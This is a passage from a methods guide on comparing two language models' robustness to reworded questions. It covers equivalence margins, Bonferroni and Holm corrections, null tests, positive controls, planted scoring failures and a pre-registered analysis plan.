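Few studies set a margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) set a margin of 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale before the main run, and three of six modified versions of a model met it.

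A difference can also be both statistically significant and within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models, all at most 4.8 points and within the study's margin of ±10. The margin determines whether such a difference matters, so a margin chosen after seeing the results is weak support for either conclusion.

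### One main comparison

The evaluator should name one pair of models, one measure and one test as the main comparison. With three independent measures tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 14%. Robustness measures are correlated, so the actual chance is lower, but still above 5%.

Finding which of several models differ requires a test for each pair. Five models form ten pairs, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold for each test from 5% to 0.5%. This raises the number of questions needed to detect a 10-point gap from 155 to 264. The Holm correction is slightly less strict. It tests the p-values from smallest to largest against thresholds of 5% divided by 10, then by 9, then by 8, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that fails.

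In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) compared nine models' published MMLU scores, applying the Holm correction for all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking weren't significant after correction, even with 14,042 questions per model. A paired test might have found more of the gaps significant, but the analysis had only total scores and couldn't pair the answers. Clear differences usually survive correction. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, 55 of 78 pairs of systems differed at the 1% level, and 48 still did after a Bonferroni correction.

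Splitting the 150 questions by subject leaves too few in each for separate tests. *PolyRoute* has about 26 questions per language, and with 25% discordance it could reliably detect only a 34-point gap at the 1% level, so it doesn't rank systems within a language. The *Qistas* software has a similar rule. It labels any group with fewer than 25 pairs an insufficient sample and gives only an interval. Results for each kind of rewording need the same caution. They can help explain the main result but shouldn't replace it.

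### Testing the experiment itself

A same-model null test checks whether the experiment finds a difference where none exists. The evaluator runs U a second time on all 900 wordings and analyses the two runs as if they came from U and V. Kaplan's study of disposition drift did this for 40 model configurations. Two of the resulting 95% intervals excluded zero, the number expected by chance, but this result is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

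For U and V, the null test could reveal a setting that changed between runs or a scorer that favours one label. It is a weaker check on the width of the intervals, because two runs of one model disagree on far fewer questions than two different models do. To check the intervals, the evaluator can randomly swap the labels U and V on each question in the real results, moving all twelve answers together. If the evaluator repeats this thousands of times, about 5% of the shuffled datasets should show a significant difference. A much higher share would suggest an error in the analysis, such as treating wordings of the same question as independent.

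A positive control checks whether the experiment finds a difference that is known to exist. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice and measured a 12-point fall in its rate of acceptable answers to the self-interest questions. In the earlier study of output quality, Kaplan included two modifications whose harm was known from previous runs. The experiment detected both and ranked them correctly, but it measured about twice the predicted harm, partly because the new run included harder problems. A positive control confirms that the experiment can detect an effect, but not that it measures the effect's size correctly.

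The evaluator can check the scoring and analysis by planting failures. In a copy of V's replies, they pick 15 questions that V answered correctly in every wording and, for each, replace the reply to one rewording with a plausible wrong answer. They then rerun the scoring and analysis. The all-correct share should fall by exactly 10 percentage points and the paraphrase accuracy by only 1.7. If either change differs, the scorer is missing errors or the analysis is combining the answers wrongly. Planted failures don't test whether the rewordings are varied enough to expose real weaknesses, so the evaluator could also include a third model that was sensitive to wording in earlier experiments.

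### A compact analysis plan

The evaluator writes down the following before either model answers a question.

1. **Models and questions.** Choose U and V from results on other questions. Fix their versions and settings, and draw the 150 questions at random from the benchmark.
2. **Rewordings and scoring.** Fix five checked rewordings per question and one scoring rule for both models, including how to mark missing answers.
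3. **Main test.** Compare the all-correct shares over six wordings with the exact McNemar test, two-sided at the 5% level. Report the four counts, the gap and its 95% interval.
4. **Expected power.** State that with 20% discordance the test has somewhat less than 80% power for a 10-point gap and under 30% for a 5-point gap. If a 5-point gap matters, use at least 626 questions.
5. **Equivalence.** Set a margin of ±10 points, if a smaller gap wouldn't affect the choice of model. Claim similar robustness only if the 90% interval lies within the margin, and otherwise call a non-significant result inconclusive.
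6. **Secondary measures.** Report the headline scores, paraphrase accuracy and conditional flip rates, with intervals from resampling whole questions. Give results by kind of rewording without significance tests.
7. **Controls.** Mix in unchanged repeats to measure rerun noise. Run the same-model null test and the planted failures before looking at the comparison between U and V.
8. **Stopping rule.** Analyse the results once, after all 1,800 answers are in. Don't add questions because the p-value is just above 5%. If the result is promising but uncertain, repeat the experiment on new questions.
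9. **Records.** Publish every answer and mark, with the question and wording it belongs to, so that others can check the discordant questions and use them to plan larger experiments.
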